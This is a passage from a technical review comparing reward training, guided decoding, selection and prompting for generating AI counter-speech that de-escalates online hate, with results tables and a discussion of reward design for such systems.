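| System | Toxicity | Politeness (0–7) | ΔH, original hater | ΔH, persuadable | ΔH, stubborn | ΔH, 30B hater |
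|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned | 0.098 | 2.63 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.305 | 0.449 |
| LLaMA2-chat | 0.068 | 3.13 | 0.297 | 0.556 | 0.281 | 0.432 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | 0.033 | 3.21 | 0.327 | 0.572 | 0.291 | 0.421 |
| DART | 0.028 | 3.40 | 0.519 | 0.568 | 0.351 | 0.451 |

The chat models wrote politer and less toxic replies than DialoGPT, but the original simulated hater answered them with more hate, so steering for politeness doesn't guarantee a calmer answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that long, detailed replies contain more errors for the hater to attack. If so, Hengle and colleagues' preference for longer replies could work against de-escalation.

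DART's lead depends heavily on which hater model replies. With the original hater, it beats DialoGPT by 0.061 and LLaMA2-chat by 0.222. With the 30-billion-parameter hater, the leads shrink to 0.002 and 0.019. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger models' positions being harder to change, so that all replies have similar effects. DART may instead have learned what works on the model that labelled its data. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the larger hater wasn't used in training.

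With the original hater, removing the hate-mitigation discriminator lowered DART's mitigation score from 0.519 to 0.449, slightly below DialoGPT's. Removing the intent discriminator lowered the score only to 0.494, but reduced the share of replies with the requested intent from 69 to 58 per cent.

The hate score also measures hostile wording better than hostile opinion. In one example, the original message claimed that Islam is irrational and incompatible with science. DART's reply led the simulated hater to abandon the claim, and the hater's answer scored 0.012. After a reply from ChatGLM2, another chat model, the hater answered that Islam "may still be incompatible with modern science". This answer kept half of the original claim but scored almost as low, at 0.027. A system steered by this score would therefore barely favor the first result over the second.

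Five volunteers also rated 200 replies on a scale of 1 to 5. DART scored highest for whether its replies could change a hater's mind, at 3.6 against 3.4 for GPT-3.5. For likely positive impact on the audience, GPT-3.5 scored 3.6 and DART 3.4. The volunteers were predicting other people's reactions, and the differences are small.

### Rewards for argument and low toxicity

Hengle and colleagues first train their system, CoARL, with two stages of instruction tuning, or fine-tuning on examples that pair an instruction with a good response. They then use reinforcement learning to reward features of the reply itself, without a simulated hater.

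The first stage trains FLAN-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, to explain hateful statements. The training covers seven kinds of explanation, including the target group, the implied meaning and how the targets might feel. Explanation matters because much hate speech is indirect. The comment "Always quiet before the headscarves show up" makes no explicit claim, but writing a good reply requires recognising that it accuses Muslim women of disturbing the peace.

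The second stage trains the model to write replies with a requested intent. It freezes the model's existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called a low-rank adapter, to preserve the model's ability to explain hateful statements.

In the third stage, PPO optimises the average of three scores, each scaled from 0 to 1:

reward = [ (1 − stance)/2 + argument quality + (1 − toxicity) ] / 3

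The stance score runs from −1, when the reply opposes the hateful message, to 1, when it supports it. The stance classifier learned from 400,000 examples, and the argument-quality model learned from people's ratings of about 27,000 arguments. Of the three scorers, only the stance classifier takes the hateful message as input. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its state after the second stage. The paper writes this penalty in the opposite direction from the one in J(q).

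Averaging lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another. The following scores are invented for replies to the comment that everyone from the neighbouring town is a thief. A courteous reply that disagrees might score −0.6 for stance, 0.8 for argument quality and 0.05 for toxicity, for a reward of 0.85. "You are an idiot" might score −0.6, 0.3 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.40. A well-written reply that agrees with the comment might score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.02. Its reward would be 0.66, well above the insult's, although it supports the hateful claim.

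Hengle and colleagues trained versions without each part of the reward:

| Version | Stance (lower = opposes more) | Argument quality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | −0.112 | 0.815 | 0.101 |
| Full reward | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 |
| No stance reward | −0.107 | 0.815 | 0.071 |
| No argument-quality reward | −0.129 | 0.804 | 0.076 |
| No toxicity reward | −0.130 | 0.823 | 0.107 |
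| GPT-4 with examples | 0.148 | 0.856 | 0.013 |

Reinforcement learning cut toxicity by a third but barely changed the other two scores. Leaving out one part of the reward made the matching score slightly worse than before reinforcement learning. These differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error, but they suggest that the model improved only on what the reward measured. Removing the explanation stage raised toxicity to 0.124, more than removing reinforcement learning did.

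The tests use scorers similar to those in the reward. Both use a toxicity model from the Detoxify library, and the developers built the reward's stance and argument models to resemble the commercial ones used in the tests. As with Quark's toxicity results, this overlap probably makes the gains look larger than they are.

GPT-4's stance scores are another reason for doubt. They averaged 0.148, meaning the classifier classified its replies as slightly supportive of the hateful messages. Yet when 35 specialists in language technology and social science compared the systems' replies, they preferred CoARL's arguments to GPT-4's only 46 per cent of the time, and to GPT-3.5's only 38 per cent. They probably wouldn't have rated GPT-4's arguments so highly if the replies had sided with the hateful messages. The classifier may have misclassified replies that acknowledge a concern before rejecting the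 claim. If so, the reward would discourage a common way of calming someone down.

The specialists did prefer CoARL to GPT-4 for following the requested intent, 61 per cent of the time. These model comparisons are now of historical interest because GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 are several generations old. The effects of adding or removing a system's components are more likely to apply to newer models.

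### Human replies as the preferred answer

Kumar and colleagues' system, HiPPrO, uses preference pairs instead of a reward model. It also starts from FLAN-T5 XXL but leaves all its weights frozen. Training adjusts only short prefixes, sets of numbers that each layer processes as if they were extra tokens. It first fits one prefix to the intent, which the paper calls the strategy, then builds on it with a second prefix for the emotion. The version with three tokens trains 589,824 numbers, about 0.005 per cent of the model's total.

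The preference stage treats the human reply to each message as preferred and the model's own first-stage reply as rejected. Its method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a term to the usual imitation loss:

−log σ( log [ odds(preferred) / odds(rejected) ] ), with odds(y) = q(y | x) / (1 − q(y | x))

If the model gives the human reply a probability of 0.2 and its own reply 0.1, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the term is 0.37. If the two replies were equally likely, the term would be 0.69. Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but the term works the same way. Unlike DPO, ORPO doesn't compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, so it needs less memory.

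In every pair, the human reply is assumed to be better, although nobody compared the two replies. The human writers also never saw how a hater would respond. This stage is therefore closer to a second round of imitation than to training on an outcome.

Preference training with ORPO had little effect on most measures. A classifier judged that 92.9 per cent of replies used the requested strategy with ORPO and 92.8 per cent without it, and similarity to the human replies barely changed. Toxicity fell from 0.111 to 0.087. Longer prefixes without preference training lowered toxicity at least as much, to 0.084 with seven tokens and 0.077 with ten, but the replies then matched the requested emotion less often.

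HiPPrO's tests also show that scores from different papers can hardly be compared. Hengle and colleagues reported that CoARL produced the requested intent 94 per cent of the time, with a toxicity of 0.067. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, on messages from the same collection, CoARL scored 38 per cent, with a toxicity of 0.258. GPT-4 without examples fell from 93 to 55 per cent on intent. Kumar and colleagues used a different intent classifier and also asked for an emotion, which may explain part of the drop in intent scores. But both papers measured toxicity with Detoxify, so a change of classifier probably does not explain the difference in toxicity.

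The human judgements differ just as much. In the earlier test, CoARL's arguments won nearly half of their comparisons with GPT-4's. In the later one, HiPPrO's arguments beat CoARL's in 97 per cent of comparisons and GPT-4's in 89 per cent. The later test used only 30 randomly chosen responses. Its judges were again specialists rating the text, so it isn't evidence about de-escalation either.

### Retrieval and human editing

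A developer can also reuse human replies more directly. Generate, Prune, Select (GPS), a 2021 pipeline that resembles best-of-n, produces many candidate replies, removes the ungrammatical ones and picks the one that best fits the hateful message. On CONAN, Saha and colleagues found that GPS's replies stayed much closer to the training replies than DialoGPT's did, with a novelty score of 0.18 compared with 0.84.

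GPS did surprisingly well with DART's simulated hater. Its hate mitigation was 0.438, higher than any prompted chat model's, although its replies were the least varied of any system. The test presents each reply to the simulated hater separately, so it doesn't penalise stock answers. A person who got the same answer several times might react differently.

Newer retrieval systems put human replies in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues tested a simple version that finds the five closest replies in the training data and gives them to an off-the-shelf model. With Mistral 7B, an open model, the generated replies had a toxicity of 0.068 and matched the requested emotion 78 per cent of the time, compared with 0.087 and 71 per cent for HiPPrO. But they used the requested strategy only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for HiPPrO.

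GPT-3.5 without examples had a toxicity of 0.0007 in the same tests, so a developer who only needs inoffensive replies has little reason to use a discriminator or reinforcement learning. These methods are more useful when the reply must follow a specific strategy, because GPT-3.5 followed the required strategy only 53 per cent of the time.

Saha and colleagues argue against posting automatic replies. They designed CounterGeDi to suggest drafts, which a moderator or a volunteer at an anti-hate organisation would edit before posting. Guided decoding suits this because the editor can adjust the tone of each draft without retraining the model, whereas CoARL lets the editor choose only the intent.

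By 2025, the line of work behind CoARL had moved from reinforcement learning to preference pairs with HiPPrO. Wang and colleagues, whose system used guided decoding, named reinforcement learning as their next step. Human editing could supply better pairs than HiPPrO's, with the edited reply as preferred and the original draft as rejected. An editor would have judged both replies, but the pair still wouldn't show how the hater responded.

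## Direct comparisons of reward training and guided decoding

A fair comparison of reward training and guided decoding would use the same base model and scorer for both. Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024) came close to such a comparison for counter-speech in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*. They trained classifiers to predict how a Reddit thread continues after a reply. They then used a classifier to select among drafts from Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, and separately trained the same model with PPO, using the classifier's label as the reward. The study tested selection among complete replies, not decoding methods that reweight tokens.

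### Predicting how a thread continues

The main outcome is conversation incivility, a measure from earlier work by Yu, Blanco and Hong. For a reply r, it is

S(r) = α · U(r) − (1 − α) · C(r)

U(r) is the sum of the square roots of the number of uncivil comments each person posts after the reply. C(r) is the same sum for civil comments. Because of the square root, one person who posts four uncivil comments adds 2 to U, while four people who post one each add a total of 4.

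Hong and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives incivility four times the weight of civility. If a reply draws one uncivil comment and three civil ones, all from different people, S is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If nobody answers, S is 0, so silence scores better than a mostly friendly discussion with one uncivil comment. Quantiles of S divide the threads into low, medium and high incivility.

The second outcome, hater re-entry, is whether the person who posted the hateful comment answers the reply directly. That person may not answer, may answer with more hate or may answer without it, and Hong and colleagues count the last as the best result.

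The classifiers were trained on threads from 39 Reddit forums likely to contain abuse. Their input is only the hateful comment and the reply, although Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the wider conversation and the people in it also affect what follows. To justify using the classifiers, the paper cites the earlier work's F1 of 0.66 to 0.75 for predicting which of two replies would lead to a more civil conversation.

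That is easier than assigning one of three levels to a single reply. On the harder task, the incivility classifier's F1 for the "low" class was only 0.29, and only 32 per cent of the pairs it labelled "low" were actually low. It labelled 48 per cent of all test pairs correctly, while always answering "medium" would have been right for 49 per cent. Unlike a constant answer, the classifier does identify some low and high threads, but it is unreliable for any single reply.

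### Selection and PPO with the same classifier

For selection, the model wrote 5 or 10 drafts, and the program kept the one that the classifier labelled "low" with the most confidence. If no draft got that label, the program picked one at random. For PPO, the incivility reward was 2 points for a reply predicted to lead to low incivility, 1 for medium and 0 for high, minus a KL penalty. The re-entry reward was 2 points for a predicted non-hateful return, 1 for no return and 0 for a hateful one. Unlike selection, PPO ignored the classifier's confidence, so a doubtful "low" got the same reward as a confident one.

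The table gives predicted outcomes on 2,843 test cases. Low incivility was the goal for both selection and PPO here, and an empty reply counts as a failure.

| System | Low incivility | Non-hateful re-entry |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 23% | 18% |
| Plain prompt, best-of-10 | 69% | 36% |
| Prompt asking for civility | 54% | 49% |
| Prompt asking for civility, best-of-10 | 86% | 55% |
| PPO | 77% | 71% |
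| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 48% |
| Human-written replies | 27% | 37% |

Best-of-10 beats PPO by 86 to 77 per cent, but its prompt included a request for civility. The paper mentions only the hateful comment as input for PPO training. If PPO was trained without the request, the closer comparison is with best-of-10 from the plain prompt, which PPO beats by 77 to 69 per cent. The request alone raised the share from 23 to 54 per cent, while replacing the 7-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one raised it only from 23 to 27 per cent.

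The extra drafts also helped less than they would have if each had an independent 23 per cent chance of the "low" label. In that case, ten drafts would include at least one such reply 93 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 69 per cent, so for some comments the model rarely or never wrote a reply with that label. For others it returned nothing, because Llama-2-7B-chat declines some hateful prompts. Even with the civility prompt and best-of-10, 8 per cent of the test cases had no reply, while the PPO model always produced one.

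The re-entry column is a partial check on the result. Neither system in this comparison used the re-entry classifier, but both classifiers learned from similar Reddit data, so it is not an independent check. PPO leads on re-entry by 71 to 55 per cent, even against selection with the civility prompt, so some of selection's lead on incivility may come from picking drafts that fit one classifier's quirks. A separate PPO run trained for re-entry reached only 62 per cent on re-entry, less than the run trained for civility, so differences of this size between PPO runs may not mean much.

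Hong and colleagues do not report the KL divergence between the PPO-trained model and the starting model. The comparison also does not account for computation, although selection needed ten drafts for each reply and PPO needed one.

### Human ratings reversed the order

Two graduate assistants then rated 50 replies from each of three systems, without knowing which system wrote them. They judged whether each reply suited the conversation, was relevant, and seemed likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation. The paper calls this last quality effectiveness.

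| System | Suitable | Relevant | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civility prompt, best-of-10 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Raters judged the system with the best predicted outcomes the least effective and the system with the worst predicted outcomes the most effective. Because the samples were small, a rough 95 per cent interval for PPO's lead over selection is wide, from −1 to 37 percentage points. Fine-tuning's lead over selection is clearer, at 8 to 44 points. Fine-tuning led PPO by four replies out of 50. The raters initially agreed on effectiveness only 64 per cent of the time, then settled their differences by discussion. Two people answering at random, with the same share of yes answers as the final labels, would agree about 57 per cent of the time.

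The selected replies probably got low ratings largely because of their format. Many were essays, letters or scripts with several speakers, and one began with a title and the greeting "Hello fellow Redditors". The classifier was trained on real Reddit replies, so it had little chance to learn that an essay is out of place. The prompted systems could also write up to 512 tokens, while the PPO settings allowed 256. PPO had different failures, such as a reply the raters rejected in which the model refused to discuss a comment about a games journalist because the comment contained a slur.

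The raters saw no unselected replies to the civility prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selection from that of the prompt. The chat model may have written essays even without selection. The reversal is good evidence that satisfying this classifier doesn't ensure a suitable reply, but poor evidence that PPO is better than selection. The predicted outcomes have a further weakness, because they came from the same classifier that was used to select the replies or train the model that wrote them. The human ratings are also only predictions, since Hong and colleagues did not post any replies, which they considered difficult and arguably unethical.

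They also applied PPO to a copy of the model that they had first fine-tuned on Reddit counter-speech. When trained for civility, this model used only words that already appeared in the dataset's human-written replies, across the whole test set. It produced fewer than one distinct word per 200 words. Before PPO, the fine-tuned model had used 147 new words, and the model trained with PPO alone used 5,575.

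The share of replies with predicted low incivility rose only from 11 to 30 per cent. The average reward before the KL penalty still rose from 0.49 to 1.28, because PPO almost eliminated replies labelled "high" and most of the rest were labelled "medium", which earned one point. This model scored 0.80 on an automatic measure of text quality, compared with 0.71 for PPO without the earlier fine-tuning. The model had probably settled on a few stock replies, a failure that neither the reward nor the quality score would reveal.

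### Token-level guidance against PPO and Quark

Deng and Raffel tested Reward-Augmented Decoding, which reweights each next token, on toxicity and sentiment, and concluded that it matches methods that retrain the model. With a weight of 50, it produced a toxic continuation for 1.4 per cent of prompts, against 3.5 per cent for Quark and 4.4 per cent for PPO. These toxicity results can't establish their conclusion, because the Quark and PPO figures came from Lu and colleagues' 2022 paper, which used an older version of Perspective API.

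The results depend heavily on the version of Perspective used. When Deng and Raffel rescored the older decoding methods in 2023, GeDi's share fell from 22 to 5.5 per cent and DExperts' from 13 to 2.1. If Quark's share fell by similar factors, it would be about 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, close to Reward-Augmented Decoding at a weight of 100. Deng and Raffel did not rescore the two reward-trained methods because both had been trained on Perspective's scores, and training on a new version's scores would have produced different models.

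The sentiment test is more informative because its classifier is a fixed, public model. Half of the table covers prompts that GPT-2 Large always continued negatively, where the aim is to produce positive continuations. The other half covers prompts that it nearly always continued positively, where the aim is to produce negative ones, so a lower share of positive continuations is better. The decoder scores k candidate tokens at each step.

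| Method | Positive after negative prompts | Perplexity | Still positive after positive prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43% | 15.2 | 32% | 15.5 |
| Quark | 47% | 14.5 | 28% | 14.7 |
| Decoding, k = 20, weight 30 | 44% | 16.7 | 50% | 17.8 |
| Decoding, k = 50, weight 30 | 52% | 25.0 | 36% | 26.5 |
| Decoding, k = 50, weight 60 | 64% | 39.2 | 29% | 40.1 |

Guided decoding can produce more positive text than either reward-trained model, PPO or Quark, but that text is considerably less fluent. When steering toward positive sentiment, it matches PPO at a slightly higher perplexity. When steering toward negative sentiment, it comes close to Quark's result only at a perplexity of about 40, while Quark's perplexity is below 15.

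PPO and Quark had an advantage because they were trained with the same classifier used to evaluate the results. The guided decoding scorer was trained on product and film reviews, including the film reviews used to train the evaluation classifier, but not on that classifier's scores. Testing with a new classifier might therefore narrow the gap in control, but it wouldn't remove the gap in perplexity, which was measured with a separate language model.

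### Comparisons at matched KL or computation

A strongly steered system can beat a mildly steered one simply because it has moved further from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues controlled for this by running each method at several strengths and plotting its results against KL divergence, up to 10 nats. They compared guided decoding with PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO with extra regularisation. They used online versions of DPO and IPO, which sample pairs of replies from the model during training and compare them by reward. All the methods started from a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS.

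The results depended on the attribute. When the reward favored length, token-by-token guidance produced longer replies at a given KL divergence than any of the three training methods. Block-by-block selection did even better, matching best-of-n. When the reward favored helpfulness and harmlessness, token-by-token guidance offered little improvement over the trained models. Block selection clearly beat PPO and IPO, but best-of-n performed best. On summaries, block selection beat IPO but again fell short of best-of-n. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, judged the replies and summaries, so the evaluation didn't rely on the reward model being optimized.

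The plots use upper bounds on the KL divergence for best-of-n and block selection, so they may understate selection's advantage. In principle, however, best-of-n can't beat reinforcement learning on average reward at a given KL, because the target distribution p∗ has the highest average reward possible at its KL and perfect training would reach it. A lower curve for PPO therefore reflects imperfect training, which more tuning, a larger model or a different training method, such as BOND, might improve.

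Mudgal and colleagues also compared systems with equal computation per reply. They let a DPO-trained model and block selection on the model without DPO training each generate 4, 8 or 16 parallel drafts. In the length test, block selection did better at all three settings, and its lead grew with the number of drafts. The comparison excludes the computation used to train the DPO model and the scorer.

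Combining the two approaches reduced the number of candidates needed. On helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO followed by block selection with 8 candidates gave about the same result as block selection alone with 32. The total KL was about 5 nats, half from training and half from selection. When Mudgal and colleagues gave the DPO model 4 candidates per reply, selecting by block and selecting whole replies worked equally well. A developer with many replies to generate could therefore use training for most of the shift and selection among a few candidates for the rest.

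### Instructions and context in the prompt

Adding an instruction to the prompt takes almost no effort, so both approaches should have to beat it. In Ashok and Póczos's tests, instructions outperformed decoding methods on other tasks as well as toxicity. Human raters gave Mistral Instruct 8.11 out of 10 for positive sentiment when the prompt asked for it, while the best decoding method on the same model scored 7.53. The scores were 7.89 and 7.21 for keeping to world news, and 7.53 and 7.03 for writing exciting story endings. On sensationalism, FUDGE nearly tied with the instruction, scoring 7.18 against 7.20.

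Guided decoding beat instructing the model on most tests of sentence counts. NeuroLogic, a decoder that drafts a likely ending for each candidate token and scores the result, wrote exactly two sentences every time, while the instructed model did so 92 per cent of the time. But when the task was to write exactly one sentence, NeuroLogic succeeded only 50 per cent of the time and the instructed model 88 per cent. Both usually failed to match exact word counts. Ashok and Póczos reported no results for FUDGE and NeuroLogic on ironic stories because both took too long to run. The tests used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and newer models would probably follow the instructions better.

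An instruction can be used together with a scorer. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, combining the civility prompt with selection worked better than using either alone. Asking for the attribute in the prompt is an easy way to improve a system that steers a model by other means.

The prompt can also contain information about the conversation. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, using 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They gave Llama-2-13B up to two earlier messages from the thread and, in some versions, ten past posts by the comment's author. They also fine-tuned versions on counter-speech, on ordinary political exchanges from Reddit, or on both. About 4,800 crowdworkers rated replies from seven of the 36 versions.

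Adding the thread and the author's past posts to the base model's prompt made its replies seem more adequate and more likely to persuade the author. These gains were small and not significant in every test. The four fine-tuned versions scored lower than the plain base model on nearly every measure except sounding human.

Two of the versions had the same context in the prompt and differed only in their weights. Cima and colleagues counted how often replies lacked any sign of moderation, such as a request to the author or an appeal to a norm. The base model always included one, while the version fine-tuned on both counter-speech and Reddit exchanges had none in 90.6 per cent of its replies. The fine-tuned version's replies were toxic 8.6 per cent of the time and averaged 17 tokens, compared with 74 for the base model.

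The base model handled the same information, so too much information in the prompt can't explain the difference. Cima and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training texts. The counter-speech examples rebut a claim without addressing the person who made it, and the Reddit exchanges are ordinary conversation, some of it toxic. A rebuttal without a request to the author can still be good counter-speech, so the 90.6 per cent reflects a change of style more than failure. The low human ratings are stronger evidence that the fine-tuning did harm.

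The fine-tuning only imitated examples, so the study doesn't show how well reward training would have worked. A reward could have penalised replies that were toxic or ignored the context. The raters judged how persuasive a reply seemed, which may not match its effect. Cima and colleagues cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which replies tailored to a hateful post increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

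Hong and colleagues' raters preferred fine-tuned replies to prompted ones, the opposite of this result. Length may explain part of the difference, since the prompted replies in the 2026 study were short enough for a forum, while many in the 2024 study read like essays. The training data, models and raters also differed, so neither result establishes whether fine-tuning in general improves counter-speech.

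Both studies found that automatic and human rankings disagree. Across the seven versions that people rated in the 2026 study, the rank correlation between the main automatic measures and human judgement (1 means identical rankings, −1 opposite ones) was −0.05 when raters saw only the comment and reply, and −0.43 when they also saw the context. A developer who chose a version using these measures could easily have picked one that people liked least.

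### Practical differences

With results this mixed, practical constraints may decide which method to use. In guided decoding, a scorer trained for one base model can be reused with another. Mudgal and colleagues trained a scorer for PaLM 2-XXS and used it without retraining for block selection with two other PaLM 2 models, where it performed about as well as best-of-n. They also combined rewards during generation. Selecting for helpfulness and harmlessness made replies longer, but adding a negative weight on length kept them at their original length and somewhat lowered the win rate.

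Guided decoding is easier to undo than reward training. An operator can stop using a separate scorer at once, whereas undoing reward training means restoring a saved copy of the original weights or detaching an adapter. This is a weakness when other people run the model, because anyone who downloads a base model with a separate scorer can leave the scorer out.

| | Reward training | Token-by-token guidance | Selection among replies | Instruction in the prompt |
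|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Train the model, and usually a reward model first | Train a scorer for unfinished text | Train a scorer for complete replies, or prompt an existing model to judge | None |
| Cost per reply | No extra computation | About 1.03 to 3.4 times the base cost for Reward-Augmented Decoding | About n times the base cost, plus scoring | A few more tokens to read |
| Access needed | Model weights, or a training service | Next-token probabilities | Finished replies | The prompt |
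| Changing the attribute later | Usually train again | Change the scorer or its weight | Change the scorer | Rewrite the instruction |
| Combining attributes | Usually train for each mixture | Add weighted scores at each token | Rank replies by a weighted score | Ask for several attributes |
| Ease of removal | Restore the old weights or detach an adapter | Switch off the scorer | Return a single unselected draft | Delete the instruction |

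## Designing a reward for de-escalation

In any method that uses a scorer, in training or during generation, the scorer defines success. A scorer for de-escalation can measure the style of the reply, the predicted course of the conversation, a simulated response to the reply, or the behaviour of real people. Each of these measures is closer to the goal than the one before it, and usually harder to obtain.

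### From style to behaviour

Style is the easiest to score, because a classifier for politeness or toxicity needs only the text of the reply. But a style score doesn't measure how people react to the reply, and often doesn't measure whether the reply is relevant to the comment. In *Machines Against Rage*, Bonaldi (2025) compared language models fine-tuned on counter-speech and found that one of their main weaknesses was vague replies that would fit almost any hateful message. A politeness classifier would give a reply like "Let's all be kind to each other" a high score under any comment.

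A classifier that predicts how a thread continues, such as Hong and colleagues' incivility model, takes other people's reactions into account. But it learns from threads in which people chose where to reply and in what tone. It may therefore rate a reply as calming when the thread was already calm.

A simulated hater, like the one in DART, avoids this problem because the developer can try any reply on the same simulated person. However, real people may not answer in the same way. In one of DART's examples, the simulated hater apologises after a single informative reply. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, replied to real xenophobic tweets and coded the senders' 418 answers. Only 13 were apologetic, while 180 repeated the hostile message or attacked the account that had replied, and 225 were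 neutral. The simulated hater also answers every time, whereas a real person can ignore the reply, delete the original post or leave.

To measure behaviour, the developer posts replies and records what people do next. This is slow, and the effects are small. In the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, 5.1 per cent of senders deleted their tweet when nobody from the study replied, compared with 8.7 per cent after a reply that asked them to consider a minority's perspective. A trial needs about 770 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. Reinforcement learning has to score thousands of different replies, so it is more realistic to use behavioural data to train or check a faster scorer. The motive is also unclear, since someone who deletes a post may have changed their mind or may just fear that an employer will see it.

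### When calm threads attract polite replies

Conversation data can mislead a scorer through confounding, where something else influences both the reply and the outcome. Suppose that calm threads end civilly 90 per cent of the time and heated ones 30 per cent, regardless of the reply. People write more politely in calm threads, so suppose that these threads contain 80 of 100 polite replies and 20 of 100 blunt ones.

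| | In calm threads | In heated threads | Civil endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 polite replies | 80, of which 72 end civilly | 20, of which 6 end civilly | 78% |
| 100 blunt replies | 20, of which 18 end civilly | 80, of which 24 end civilly | 42% |

Politeness appears to raise the rate of civil endings from 42 to 78 per cent, although it has no effect. A discriminator given only the replies would learn these percentages. An ordinary accuracy test on new threads from the same forum wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those threads contain the same pattern. If a developer then steered a model to be polite every time, the predicted rate of civil endings would be 78 per cent, but the actual rate in heated threads would stay at 30 per cent.

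The bias can also run the other way. If experienced counter-speakers seek out the worst threads, their replies will appear to make conversations worse.

If the data include how heated each thread was before the reply, the developer can compare replies in similarly heated threads. Calm threads end civilly 90 per cent of the time after either kind of reply, so the apparent effect disappears. Matching does this for several characteristics at once. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, studied 16,513 newcomers to 104 hateful Reddit forums. They matched similar users in threes: one who received counter-speech, one who received another kind of reply and one who received none. Newcomers who received counter-speech were less likely to keep posting in the forum. Toxic counter-speech made no clear difference to whether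 they stayed, but made further hostility in the same discussion more likely.

Matching also supports a finding that doesn't fit the usual rewards for argument quality. In more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* found the least subsequent hate after plain opinions without insults, even when these weren't factual. However, matching can only adjust for recorded variables, and people may be more likely to state plain opinions in discussions that are already cooling down, for reasons that don't appear in the data.

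Random assignment also controls for unrecorded causes. If a coin flip decides whether each thread gets a polite or a blunt reply, and half of the threads are calm, about 60 per cent of threads will end civilly after either kind of reply. Any difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the replies. A system that already writes several drafts could collect such data by posting a randomly chosen draft in a small share of threads and recording the outcome.

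Randomly assigning replies doesn't show which feature of a reply matters. If the polite replies are also longer, the trial can't separate the effect of politeness from that of length. To isolate politeness, each pair of replies must differ only in tone. The results also cover only the kinds of reply in the trial, and a model may start producing other kinds during training.

### Combining scores

A good reply has to be calm and answer the comment, so most rewards combine several scores. The simplest way is a weighted sum. Suppose one reply scores 0.95 for politeness and 0.20 for relevance, while another scores 0.60 and 0.50. With equal weights, the first gets 0.575 and the second 0.55, so the polite but largely irrelevant reply wins. Raising the weight on relevance to 0.54 is barely enough to reverse the order, and a reply that scored 1.00 for politeness and 0.20 for relevance would still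 beat the second one.

A floor rejects any reply that scores below a minimum on one measure. With a minimum relevance of 0.40, the second reply wins however polite the first one is. In best-of-n, the developer checks each draft against the floor and needs a rule for when none passes. In reinforcement learning, a GRPO group gives no reward signal if every reply falls below the floor and earns zero. The developer can avoid this by giving failed replies a low reward that still rises with relevance.

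Constrained optimisation sets a requirement for the average instead. To make replies as polite as possible while keeping average relevance at 0.40 or more, the program uses

reward = politeness + μ · (relevance − 0.40)

The method raises μ, the penalty for irrelevance, when average relevance is below 0.40 and lowers it when the average is above. With only these two replies to choose from and no KL penalty, μ settles at about 1.17, where both earn the same reward. The developer doesn't have to guess μ, but the system can then give the irrelevant reply one time in three and still average exactly 0.40 for relevance.

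Multiplying the scores is a compromise between adding them and setting a floor. The products are 0.19 and 0.30, so the relevant reply gets the higher reward, and scores of 0.39 and 0.41 are treated similarly because there is no fixed cut-off. For de-escalation, floors make most sense for things every reply must do, such as addressing the comment and avoiding slurs. Weights are better for qualities that can be traded against each other, such as warmth and detail.

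Length needs separate attention because many scorers give longer replies higher scores, as the increasingly long turns of Zhu and colleagues' chatbot suggest. One correction is to estimate how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount. If it rises by 0.02 for every ten words, a 60-word reply scoring 0.70 drops to 0.58 and a 20-word reply scoring 0.65 drops to 0.61, so the shorter reply ranks higher. This overcorrects if longer replies really do calm people, and only a trial that varies length at random can show whether they do.

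### Silence, and whose response counts

A reward based on the number of hostile messages scores silence as success, as Hong and colleagues' incivility measure does when nobody answers. Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, tested replies to people who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. Over the next four weeks, people assigned to receive an appeal to empathy sent 1.3 fewer such tweets on average than the control group, but also 91.6 fewer tweets in total. The xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, found a similar pattern in a campaign against ethnic hate in Nigeria. Hate posts fell by 2.5 per cent and all posts by 4.6 per cent, although the difference between the two declines could easily be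 due to chance.

When a newcomer stops posting in a hate forum, as in the study by Hickey and colleagues, the result can be good because the forum loses a potential member. But in an ordinary forum, someone who stops posting may have taken the same views elsewhere or stopped posting altogether.

Insults may stop because the person under attack has left the thread, and a score based on hostility in the thread would count this as de-escalation. A better reward would distinguish whether the attacker returns civilly, returns with more hate or stays silent, as Hong and colleagues' re-entry reward does. It would also record whether the people attacked keep posting.

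The best reply can depend on whose response is measured. A reply that concedes half of a stereotype might calm the hater but insult the people the stereotype describes. A sarcastic reply might amuse bystanders but enrage the hater. The review *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (2023) concludes that findings depend heavily on the outcome measured, as well as on the speaker, the target of the hate and the strategy. Some studies it covers found that counter-speech made bystanders and targets feel more empowered, while others found that it encouraged more hate.

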